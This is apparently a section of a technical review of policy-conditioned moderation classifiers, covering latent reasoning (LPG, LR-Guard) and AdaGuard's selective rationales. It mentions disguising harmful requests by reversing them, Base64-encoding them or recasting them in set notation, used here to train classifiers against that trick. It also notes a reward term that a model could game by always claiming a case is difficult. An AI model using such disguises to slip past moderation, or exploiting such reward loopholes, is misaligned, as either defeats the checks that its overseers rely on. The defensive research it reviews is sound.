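The order of the rules shouldn't affect the verdict unless the policy says it does. Li and colleagues gave four models the same rules in different orders and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. They used 2,000 examples from GuardSet-X, a dataset with rules from fields such as finance, education and social media.

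| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Same verdict in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

Thinking made Qwen3-4B more consistent. DynaGuard-8B was also more consistent than Qwen3-4B without thinking, but its accuracy fell by 7.4 points when the order changed, so most of the verdicts it changed must have gone from right to wrong. It is unclear why it did so much better with the original order, since it was not trained on GuardSet-X.

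The paper also cites the large standard deviations of the consistency scores, 31 to 47 points, as a sign that verdicts change arbitrarily. They add no information. Each example counts as either consistent or inconsistent, and for such a score with mean $m$ the standard deviation is always

$$\sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

For a mean of 0.796 this gives 0.403, which is the 40.3 points printed for Qwen3-4B.

A classifier that judged only the text would give the same verdict in every order, so consistency alone does not show that a model uses the policy. Such a classifier would fail the removal test, however. Qwen3-4B did better on both tests with thinking turned on, which is good evidence that written reasoning helps a model use the policy if it has had no special training for the task. Song and colleagues found the same on images with Qwen models that had no such training.

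The tests are less informative about trained classifiers. Li and colleagues treat DynaGuard as a classifier that doesn't reason and report no results for its rationale mode. GuardReasoner-3B writes rationales but learned to do so only for general harm, and it was the least consistent of the four.

### How LPG reaches a verdict

LPG starts from Qwen3-4B and follows a fixed sequence. It works out what the user wants, then which rules are relevant and whether the text breaks them, and finally gives a verdict that names the violated rules. Written out in full, its answer to the kettle example might read:

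> Intent: The customer wants to return a kettle that has started to leak.
>
> Policy analysis: Policy 1 allows returns only for orders placed in the last 60 days. The chatbot approved a return after 79 days, which violates this policy.
>
> Verdict: unsafe, policy 1

LPG numbers the rules from zero, so the shop's second rule is policy 1. The intent analysis comes first because users sometimes hide a harmful request in a role-play or a hypothetical question. The policy analysis covers only the rules that seem relevant, which saves time, but the model can overlook a rule that applies.

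The finished classifier generates only the last line, the verdict. SaFo-Lab's model card, *LPG_4B*, gives the expected output as "safe" or "unsafe, policy N". Ten internal vectors replace the text before it, four for intent and six for policy analysis.

Normally, a language model turns its internal state into a choice of one token, then reads that token as its next input. This discards most of what the state contained. In a latent step, the model skips the choice of token. A small network, Proj, converts the state $h_t$ directly into the next input $e_{t+1}$:

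$$e_{t+1} = \text{Proj}(h_t)$$

The model writes its verdict after ten such steps, which add computation, as rationale mode does, but produce no text. LPG therefore separates two possible benefits of a rationale: better verdicts and an explanation for people.

Latent steps also remove a source of randomness, because the model samples no tokens during them. Li and colleagues ran several models 15 times on the same 100 examples with different random seeds and temperatures. LPG's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points, compared with 2.65 for Qwen3-4B with thinking.

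### Teaching the vectors to replace text

Nobody can write down the correct values of the ten vectors, so LPG learns them indirectly from written rationales. Its training combines four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explain}}$$

| Loss | What it trains the model to do |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ | Give the right verdict and rule numbers after the latent steps |
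| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$ | Reach the internal state it would have had after a written rationale |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$ | Write the full rationale, so that it keeps this ability |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{explain}}$ | Keep enough information in the vectors to reproduce a short summary of each stage |

The distillation loss matters most. In the paper's pseudocode, the network processes each training example twice, once with the latent steps and once with the written rationale. The main part of the loss compares the two internal states just before the verdict, in each of the network's $L$ layers:

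$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\text{SmoothL1}\left(h_l^{\text{latent}},\, h_l^{\text{written}}\right)}{\sigma\left(h_l^{\text{written}}\right)}$$

SmoothL1 measures the distance between the two states, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ puts all layers on the same scale. If the loss reached zero, the model would be in the same state after ten vectors as after a whole rationale, and would give the same verdict. A smaller term compares the states at the end of the intent and policy stages.

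When Li and colleagues removed the comparison before the verdict, accuracy on GuardSet-X fell by nearly 20 points, more than when they removed any other rationale-based loss. That would put LPG at about 77%, close to the 75.6% that Qwen3-4B scored without training. This is surprisingly low for a model still learning from correct verdicts on the same dataset. The other losses and settings may have worked badly without the missing term, so the 20-point drop is probably not a fair measure of what rationales contribute.

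Qwen3-32B, a larger model that received the correct verdict and rule numbers in advance, wrote the rationales that the vectors learn from. Some of these rationales are faulty, as samples on the dataset's card, *latent policy guard 40k*, show. In one, a user asks a chatbot about mixing nutrients for hydroponic plants. Policy 1 bans advice on growing psychedelic mushrooms, and policy 2 requires the answer in LaTeX, a typesetting format. According to the label, the chatbot broke policy 2. The rationale quotes the mushroom rule, calls it policy 2, and gives possible misuse of the nutrient information as the reason for the violation. Another summary states that a policy "is cited as violated, though the LaTeX formatting is correct".

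Li and colleagues trained LPG on about 40,000 examples, including 13,500 from DynaBench and 7,491 from GuardSet-X. The rest came from general safety datasets, to which they added rules based on each dataset's harm categories. For each of these examples, they drew a new selection of rules and shuffled them so that LPG could not rely on their order. *SingGuard*'s developers also vary the order, number and titles of the rules. But when an example was unsafe, Li and colleagues always kept the violated rule in the list. They describe no training examples that teach LPG to change its verdict when that rule is removed.

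### No deliberation, latent steps and written rationales

To test LPG, Li and colleagues altered DynaBench. They shuffled the rules in half of the examples, and in 30% of the violations they removed the violated rules and changed the label to "safe". They compared versions of LPG with different numbers of latent steps and one that writes its rationale. The counts of correct verdicts are based on the test's 543 examples.

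| Before the verdict | Accuracy | Correct verdicts | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.14% | 370 | – |
| Ten latent steps | 72.19% | 392 | 0.87 seconds |
| A larger number of latent steps | 73.48% | 399 | 1.34 seconds |
| Written rationale | about 73.1% | 397 | about 4.2 seconds |

The latent version kept most of the written version's advantage and took about a fifth of the time. Their scores differ by only five correct verdicts, too few to say which is more accurate. The latent version's gain of 22 correct verdicts over the version without deliberation is more convincing. That gain would be about 2.4 standard errors if those two versions disagreed on 15% of the examples, though another training run could still give a different gap.

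This is better evidence for deliberation than DynaGuard's ablation, in which rationales and GRPO did not improve results on DynaBench. The training data may explain the difference. DynaGuard's label-only version was trained on 40,000 DynaBench examples, while LPG was trained on 13,500. If training on varied policies can replace written reasoning, a classifier with less of that training should benefit more from deliberation.

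It is less clear which part of the method helped. The paper describes the version with no latent steps as a direct classifier fitted to the same data, but doesn't say whether that classifier was also trained with the distillation loss. The four-point difference reflects the extra computation in the latent steps, and if the direct classifier was trained without that loss, it also reflects what the model learned from rationales during training.

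The four points also don't show that LPG's verdicts depend more on the policy. Only 10% to 15% of the altered examples omit a violated rule from the policy, and the paper gives no separate score for them. Changing labels to "safe" also favours a model that rarely flags anything. Qwen3-4B without thinking had an accuracy of 56.9% on the original DynaBench and 63.1% on the altered version, which was supposed to be harder.

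DynaGuard-8B scored 71.82% on the altered test, with only two fewer correct verdicts than LPG. LPG may be much better than DynaGuard at noticing a missing rule, but Li and colleagues don't report DynaGuard's results on either of the tests they began with. Running the removal test on all the versions in the table would answer the question directly.

LPG scored 96.85% on GuardSet-X, far above DynaGuard-8B's 81.65%, but only LPG had trained on that dataset. A classifier may also do well there by recognizing harmful text without using a policy. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the dataset, reports an F1 of 86.5 on the finance section for WildGuard, a model that can't take a policy as input.

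### PolicyGuardBench and a confusing citation

PolicyGuardBench is a better test of whether LPG can handle an unfamiliar kind of policy. Wen, Mo and colleagues built it from 733 records of AI agents using websites (*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, 2025). Each record lists the agent's steps, such as clicking a link or filling in a form, and the classifier decides whether they broke a given rule. In the paper's main illustration, an agent buying food for a party breaks one rule by adding alcohol to the basket, and two others by ordering more than one cake and spending over $200. The last two violations depend on several steps together.

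GPT-4o wrote most of the rules, and gpt-oss-120b labelled most of the roughly 60,000 pairs of rules and records. People who relabelled 287 pairs agreed with the original labels on 89.8% of them.

| Model | F1 on PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.77 |
| LPG | 77.85 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 77.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.48 |

Li and colleagues present this as a test on unseen data, but that seems doubtful because their paper cites Wen and colleagues' work as the source of both PolicyGuardBench and GuardSet-X. LPG was trained on GuardSet-X, so if the two datasets are the same or overlap, it would have an unfair advantage.

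The citation seems to be a mistake. According to the card for LPG's training data, the GuardSet-X examples come from Poly-Guard, and PolicyGuardBench is not among the seven sources. The two datasets also differ in content. For Poly-Guard, Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policies from companies, regulators and professional bodies, extracted over 1,000 rules, and had language models write statements, requests and conversations that follow or break those rules. Poly-Guard contains no records of agents using websites. PolicyGuardBench therefore appears to be new to LPG in both subject and format.

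The result gives little support to latent reasoning, because LPG is only 0.83 points ahead of DynaGuard-4B and the two models had different training data. The 77.85 figure may also be a copying error, since it is identical to LPG's average F1 on GuardSet-X and the altered DynaBench in the paper's main table.

The same table's HarmBench F1 score for Llama Guard 3 is also almost certainly wrong. The paper gives 67.96, the same as for ShieldGemma. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) lists the same scores for ShieldGemma, GPT-4o and GuardReasoner, but 98.94 for Llama Guard 3. With that figure, Llama Guard 3 would beat LPG, which is in first place with 96.44.

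A label-only classifier can do much better than LPG on PolicyGuardBench if it trains on the benchmark's own examples. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way, and it reached an F1 of 87.6 without any deliberation. It did nearly as well on unfamiliar websites. When they repeatedly trained it on four of the benchmark's five areas, such as shopping and maps, its average F1 was 93.2 on those four and 90.9 on the fifth. The fifth area still had the same format and the same kind of machine-written rules, so LPG faced a larger change between training and testing.

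### LR-Guard and other latent classifiers

In October, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduced LR-Guard, a classifier for general harm that also replaces written rationales. Its teacher, ARBITER, writes the best case that a prompt is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and compares them. LR-Guard has 32 special input tokens for these three steps and processes them all in a single pass, whereas LPG computes its vectors one after another.

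Latent Policy Guardrail trained LR-Guard separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three. LR-Guard had a higher F1 than its teacher in six of the nine combinations. No difference was larger than 1.5 points, and the average gain was 0.2 points, so the two are about equally accurate. LR-Guard took 0.51 seconds to produce a verdict and a list of unsafe phrases, compared with 9.82 seconds for ARBITER.

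The written reasoning may have contributed little to accuracy, so LR-Guard's equal accuracy does not show that it retained useful reasoning. On the WildGuardMix test, ARBITER scored 89.1, LR-Guard 88.9 and the original WildGuard classifier, which writes no rationale, also 88.9. All three were trained on WildGuardMix. Islam and colleagues do not report the direct control, a version of LR-Guard without the special tokens.

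Latent Policy Guardrail does test whether the tokens affect the verdict. The test replaces each prompt's internal states at the 32 positions with those from another prompt. When both prompts had the same label, LR-Guard on average became more confident in the right answer. When the labels differed, it generally became less confident. The states evidently carry information about the verdict, but the test doesn't show whether they contain two competing arguments or only an early decision that the prompt is safe or unsafe.

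Results from two similar classifiers are also close to those of GuardReasoner, which writes out its rationales. Sai and colleagues trained their latent version on GuardReasoner's data. It averaged an F1 of 84.2 on five sets of prompts, compared with 84.4 for GuardReasoner, and ran 12.9 times as fast. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report gains of 1.0 to 1.8 points over GuardReasoner. But they started from GuardReasoner's finished models and trained them further, which could account for some of the gain.

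LR-Guard, RealGuard, and Sai and colleagues' classifier all judge general harm, with no custom policy in the input. Their results show that latent steps can match written rationales on tasks where rationales make little difference. Rules that require counting, like the shop's 60-day limit, would be a harder test. DynaBench contains some of these rules, but Li and colleagues don't report a separate score for them.

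### When nobody can read the rationale

LPG's verdict is still useful to a moderator because it names a rule. If "unsafe, policy 1" keeps turning out to be a false alarm, the shop can rewrite policy 1, its rule on returns. But the verdict doesn't show how LPG applied the rule. It would be the same whether the model had counted 79 days correctly or had assumed a 30-day limit. Li and colleagues also report only how often LPG was right about "safe" or "unsafe", not how often it named the right rule.

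LPG gives no rule number with a "safe" verdict, so its missed violations are the hardest errors to investigate, and it misses many. On the original DynaBench, its accuracy was slightly higher than DynaGuard-4B's (73.9% compared with 71.8%), but its F1 was lower (61.3 compared with 69.9). These figures imply that LPG found about 112 violations and DynaGuard-4B about 178, so at least 66 of LPG's roughly 142 errors were missed violations.

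LR-Guard and RealGuard can produce an explanation on request. In LR-Guard, a second component turns the internal states back into the three parts of the teacher's rationale. One person compared 100 of these reconstructions with the originals. All three parts kept their meaning in 72 cases. The conclusion agreed with LR-Guard's verdict in 85 cases, so in the other 15 a moderator would have read an argument that didn't match the decision.

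RealGuard uses a separate small model to write its explanations, and a language model judged up to 87.7% of them acceptable. But an acceptable explanation may have little to do with how the classifier decided. In both systems, the component that writes the explanation also receives the original text, so it could produce a plausible reason without using the classifier's internal states. Researchers could test this by replacing those states with ones from a different prompt. If the explanation stayed the same, it would not be describing the classifier's reasoning.

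Written rationales can also be misleading, as OpenAI warns about gpt-oss-safeguard. Still, a reader who finds an invented 30-day limit in a rationale written before the verdict has found a possible cause of the error, whereas an explanation written afterwards could not have affected the verdict.

LPG's training also includes writing full rationales, so a service might be able to generate one when a customer complains. This would require running the model again with written text in place of the vectors. The new run might reach a different verdict, and its rationale would then support that verdict rather than the service's original decision.

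## AdaGuard: writing rationales only for difficult cases

Kazemi Rad and colleagues at Capital One introduced AdaGuard in October 2026. It keeps the written rationale that LPG replaces, but learns to write one only for verdicts that look difficult. During training, the researchers compared the model's verdicts with and without a rationale on the same text and policy, so they could count how often a rationale corrected an error and how often it introduced one.

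### One message, several policies

AdaGuard checks what users type, not what the chatbot answers. It receives a message and a numbered list of policies, and gives a separate verdict for each policy. An instruction in the input selects one of three modes:

- **Label-only mode:** AdaGuard lists the verdicts and nothing else.
- **Rationale mode:** It first analyses the message. For each policy, it then explains what the policy covers and whether the message complies.
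- **Selective mode:** It also analyses the message first. It then predicts whether each policy is difficult to apply and writes a rationale only if the prediction is "High".

Unlike those in label-only mode, the immediate verdicts in selective mode follow an analysis of the message. If a user has disguised a request by writing it backwards, AdaGuard can decode it in that analysis, which can improve every later verdict.

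The researchers trained two small models, Google's Gemma4-E4B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-4B, first with supervised fine-tuning on examples of all three modes and then with GRPO.

### Which cases count as difficult

The researchers used Gemma-4-31B and the two gpt-oss models to label the difficulty of each message-policy pair. Each model gave 32 verdicts on each pair. A pair counted as difficult if any of the three models gave its most common verdict less than 85% of the time, which means 27 or fewer times out of 32.

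This rule measures whether each model gives consistent verdicts on the same pair. If one model always answers "violation" and the other two always answer "compliance", the pair counts as easy. So does a pair that all three consistently get wrong. Near the threshold, whether a pair counts as easy or difficult depends partly on chance. If each model independently gives one verdict 90% of the time, the rule labels the pair difficult about half the time.

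A pair can also be difficult because the message is hard to read. The researchers disguised about 31,000 messages, for example by reversing the text, encoding it in Base64 or rewriting a request in the notation of set theory. They aimed for disguised messages to make up about 40% of the fine-tuning data and 60% of the GRPO data.

### Rewarding rationales that help

In the GRPO stage, whenever AdaGuard predicted that a pair was difficult and wrote a rationale, the researchers also sampled a label-only verdict on that pair, and the reward depended on both verdicts. The fictional examples below use the policy "Users may not ask for anyone's contact details, except the office address of a public official."

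| Message | Label-only verdict | Verdict after rationale | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the address of the mayor's office?" | Violation (wrong) | Compliance (right), because the rationale notes the exception | +1.5 |
| "What is the mayor's mobile number?" | Violation (right) | Compliance (wrong), because the rationale stretches the exception to phone numbers | −1.25 |
| "My ex has moved. Which street do I send the flowers to?" | Compliance (wrong) | Compliance (wrong) | −0.75 |
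| "Where can I write to my senator at work?" (labelled difficult) | Compliance (right) | Compliance (right) | +1.0 |
| "How long should I boil an egg?" (labelled easy) | Compliance (right) | Compliance (right) | +0.8 |

When AdaGuard skips the rationale, a correct verdict earns +1.0 and a wrong one −0.5. These values determine when a rationale is worth writing. Let $c$ be the share of verdicts that rationales correct, $s$ the share they spoil, $w$ the share that are wrong either way, and $e$ the share that are right either way on pairs labelled easy. If skipping would give the same verdict as the label-only run, writing rationales changes the average reward by

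$$\Delta = 2c - 2.25s - 0.25w - 0.2e$$

On this score alone, rationales have to correct at least nine verdicts for every eight they spoil.

The reward also depends on the rationale's quality, as graded by gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model. A top grade raises the reward for a corrected verdict from 1.5 to 2.25. A good grade can't raise the reward for an unnecessary rationale above 1.0, the reward for correctly skipping it, and it can't reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict.

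A separate part of the reward depends on whether AdaGuard chooses to reason. If it predicts that a pair is difficult and writes a full rationale, it gets +1 whatever the difficulty label. If it predicts that the pair is easy and skips the rationale, it gets +1 when the label is "easy" but −1.5 when the label is "difficult". AdaGuard can therefore always get +1 from this part of the reward by calling every pair difficult and writing a full rationale.

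That probably explains an ablation result on Gemma4-E4B. Without the comparison between reasoned and unreasoned verdicts, the model was writing rationales for almost every policy by about step 60 of training. With the comparison and the quality grade, it wrote them for 37% of policies and reached an F1 of 80.0, about the same as the versions that always reasoned. Removing only the quality grade lowered these figures to 25% and 78.1. The comparison evidently keeps this model selective, but it may be needed only because another part of the reward encourages constant reasoning.

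Supervised fine-tuning alone had the opposite problem. After that stage, Gemma4-E4B wrote rationales for only 0.4% of policies in selective mode, and Nemotron-Nano-4B wrote none. Only about 16% of the policies in the fine-tuning data counted as difficult, so the models may have learned that "easy" is usually the right prediction.

### Accuracy and cost in the three modes

The table gives results for the fully trained Gemma4-E4B. The general safety column averages five benchmarks.

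| Mode | F1, unseen policies | F1, general safety | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 86.6 | 89.8 | 116 | 2.64 |
| Rationale | 88.2 | 90.0 | 1,069 | 11.55 |
| Selective | 88.2 | 90.8 | 669 | 7.45 |

Rationales raised F1 on unseen policies by 1.6 points, more than sampling error would explain on a test this large. Selective mode kept the whole gain with 37% fewer tokens. It wrote rationales for only 32% of the policies in this test, but the saving wasn't larger, probably because it still analysed every message. It also took almost three times as long as label-only mode.

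In these scores, a message counts as a violation if it breaks any policy on the list, so a classifier can flag the wrong policy and still be scored as correct. When the researchers scored each policy separately, F1 in selective mode was 80.1.

Gemma-4-26B, a larger general-purpose model with no moderation training, scored 88.8 on the unseen policies in 3.91 seconds. It generated 121 tokens per message, about as many as AdaGuard generates for its verdicts alone. A service with enough memory for this model could therefore match AdaGuard's accuracy in about half the time of selective mode. However, a closely related model wrote the test labels, which may have raised Gemma-4-26B's score.

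### Corrected and spoiled verdicts

By the end of GRPO training, Gemma4-E4B's rationales changed about 23% of the validation verdicts they accompanied from wrong to right and about 17% from right to wrong. For Nemotron-Nano-4B, the figures were 20% and 18%.

The difference between the two percentages is the change in accuracy on the pairs where the model reasoned, which was six percentage points for Gemma. Gemma wrote rationales for about half of the validation policies, so its accuracy across all of them rose by roughly three points. Nemotron gained two points on the 43% of policies for which it wrote rationales, or less than one point overall.

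The spoiled verdicts are more direct evidence of harm from reasoning than the lower scores that Dong and colleagues found in thinking mode, because each one is paired with a correct verdict that the same model gave without a rationale. But a rationale need not have caused every change. A model that samples its answers can also contradict itself when it answers twice without reasoning. If it is right with probability $a$ each time, and the two answers are independent, the second answer corrects the first with probability

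$$(1-a)\,a$$

and spoils it with the same probability. At $a = 0.75$, both are about 19%, close to Nemotron's figures. The researchers used a low sampling temperature, which makes so much random variation less likely, but they don't report how often two label-only verdicts differed. Without that control, the net gain is more informative than either percentage.

The same caution applies to comparing AdaGuard with Na's results. In AdaGuard, about 40% of Gemma's reasoned verdicts differed from the label-only ones. Na found that new rationales changed GuardReasoner's verdict on only about 5% of inputs, and GuardReasoner-VL's on 2.5% of text inputs, but Na compared one rationale with another and did not select difficult cases.

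### Gains on difficult pairs

Rationales helped mainly on the pairs labelled difficult. Before GRPO, they raised Gemma4-E4B's F1 on these pairs by 7 to 9 points, in the original model and after supervised fine-tuning. On easy pairs, F1 stayed between 85 and 90 with or without rationales. For the fully trained Nemotron-Nano-4B, rationales raised F1 on difficult pairs from 21.8 to 44.9, and selective mode reached 44.8.

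This pattern supports the idea behind selective reasoning and helps explain why average benchmark scores often hide any benefit. But an F1 of 44.9 is still poor, and Nemotron's large gain started from a very low score. Kazemi Rad and colleagues don't report the corresponding gain for the fully trained Gemma model.

Some of the gain may come from decoding disguised messages. Intermediate steps are obviously useful for writing out a reversed or encoded request, but this has little to do with interpreting a policy. The researchers tried to choose held-out test categories that included disguised messages. Separate scores for plain and disguised messages would show whether rationales also help with difficult policies.

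The test also has a larger share of difficult pairs than ordinary traffic probably would. Most messages came with far more easy policies than difficult ones, so the researchers pruned the data to make it more balanced. In the test set, this reduced the average number of policies per message from 12 to 6.6, and about 31% of the remaining pairs were difficult. With a smaller share of difficult pairs, the average gain from rationales would be smaller, but selective mode would save more by writing fewer of them.

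### Labels made with reasoning

Gemma-4-31B wrote the verdict labels for training and testing. Before each verdict, it analysed the message, explained the policy and worked out whether the message complied, the same sequence AdaGuard learns. gpt-oss-120b then graded each answer and sent weak ones back for another attempt.

A "corrected" verdict is therefore one that a rationale changed to match Gemma-4-31B's reasoned verdict. Suppose Gemma-4-31B wrongly reasons that the exception for office addresses also covers the mayor's mobile number. If AdaGuard's rationale makes the same mistake, its new verdict counts as a correction and its label-only verdict of "violation" counts as an error. This bias could be strongest on difficult pairs, where at least one of the three models did not always give the same verdict. The largest reported gains are on these pairs, so those gains most need checking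 by people.

The human validation doesn't settle this. One annotator scored 82 of Gemma-4-31B's rationales on five criteria, and the researchers compared the results with gpt-oss-120b's decisions to accept or reject them. The annotator and gpt-oss-120b agreed in 76 of the 82 cases (92.7%) on whether the final verdict was correct. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, averaged 0.86 across the five criteria.

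These results suggest that the automated check is reasonably reliable, but they don't include an error rate for the test labels or separate results for difficult pairs. Six disagreements in 82 is also a high rate compared with a gain of 1.6 points. A better test would have several people label a few hundred difficult pairs without seeing any rationale, then score all three modes against those labels.

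### How new the test policies are

To choose the unseen policies, the researchers grouped 130 harm categories from public datasets into 20 clusters with similar names. They held out one category from each cluster for testing and removed its messages and policies from the training data. The test therefore covered many kinds of harm, but closely related categories usually remained in the training data. For example, a model could train on several categories of abusive language and then be tested on "Bullying & Harassment".

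The reserved categories alone produced too few violations, so the researchers had a language model write more policies for the categories of the test messages. Another model sorted all the test policies into 15 broad groups. No group name exactly matches a training category, but the groups include standard subjects such as hate speech, self-harm and privacy violations.

A classifier can also do fairly well on this test without reading the policies. WildGuard, which doesn't take a policy as input, scored 77.5. AdaGuard beat two other policy-conditioned classifiers, DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, but the comparison is uneven because only AdaGuard had trained on policies from the same synthetic process as the test policies. Kazemi Rad and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose testing on policies from real deployments.

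### Can a model recognize difficult cases?

AdaGuard wrote rationales for about 32% of the policies in the test, and about 31% of pairs were labelled difficult. The researchers don't report how far the two groups overlap, so the similar rates don't show that AdaGuard chose the right pairs. One useful control would write rationales for a random third of the policies, and another would analyse the message and then give only verdicts. If either scored 88.2, AdaGuard's predictions of difficulty would not explain its accuracy.

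*SingGuard* describes a simpler way to choose which cases need reasoning. Its classifier goes through the rules one by one only if the probability of its first word, "safe" or "unsafe", is too low. On 2,000 cases with altered policies, it had an accuracy of 72.0% without reasoning and took an average of 0.43 seconds. Reasoning on every case raised accuracy to 74.2% but took an average of 7.28 seconds, while the selective method had an accuracy of 73.8% and took an average of 0.67 seconds.

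The selective method kept most of a small gain while adding little time. If the times come from the same cases, the classifier reasoned about fewer than one in ten of them. This method can save more time than AdaGuard because it writes nothing further when the classifier is confident. But a model can be confidently wrong, especially about an unfamiliar policy, and the developers warn that the classifier's confidence may become unreliable when the data change. Kazemi Rad and colleagues did not compare AdaGuard's learned choice with a confidence threshold on the same model.

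*AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025) provides separate evidence that models respond to difficulty. The study showed 1,854 American adults pairs of synthetic social media posts and asked which was more likely to violate a policy. In the current version, from November 2026, six reasoning models judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained a slur, people took 31% longer and the models generated 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens.

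For single pairs, the correlation between human response time and the length of a model's reasoning was only 0.15 to 0.19. Much of the variation in human response times comes from differences in reading speed and attention, not difficulty. When Davidson averaged the results for each combination of slurs, the correlation rose to 0.85 to 0.93. Reasoning length therefore seems to reflect which kinds of cases people find difficult, but it is a weak guide to any single decision.

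AdaGuard has a harder task, because it must predict difficulty before it writes the rationale. The length of a rationale is known too late to save computation, though it could help a service decide which cases to send to a moderator. The models chose the same post as the human participant 75% to 95% of the time on the fifth of pairs where they reasoned least, but only 51% to 63% of the time (guessing would give 50%) on the fifth where they reasoned longest.

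Longer reasoning did not always mean closer attention to the rules. When two posts used equally offensive language, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning summaries more often mentioned other details, such as the topic or the number of likes. In one case the model judged a post with 26 likes to be worse than one with two, because more people would see it. Davidson's task has no correct answers, so it can't show whether such reasoning improved the choices. In Na's test of GuardReasoner-VL, which had correct answers, the correlation between a rationale's length and the accuracy of its verdict was −0.03. This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning was useless, because harder cases may lead to both longer rationales and more errors.
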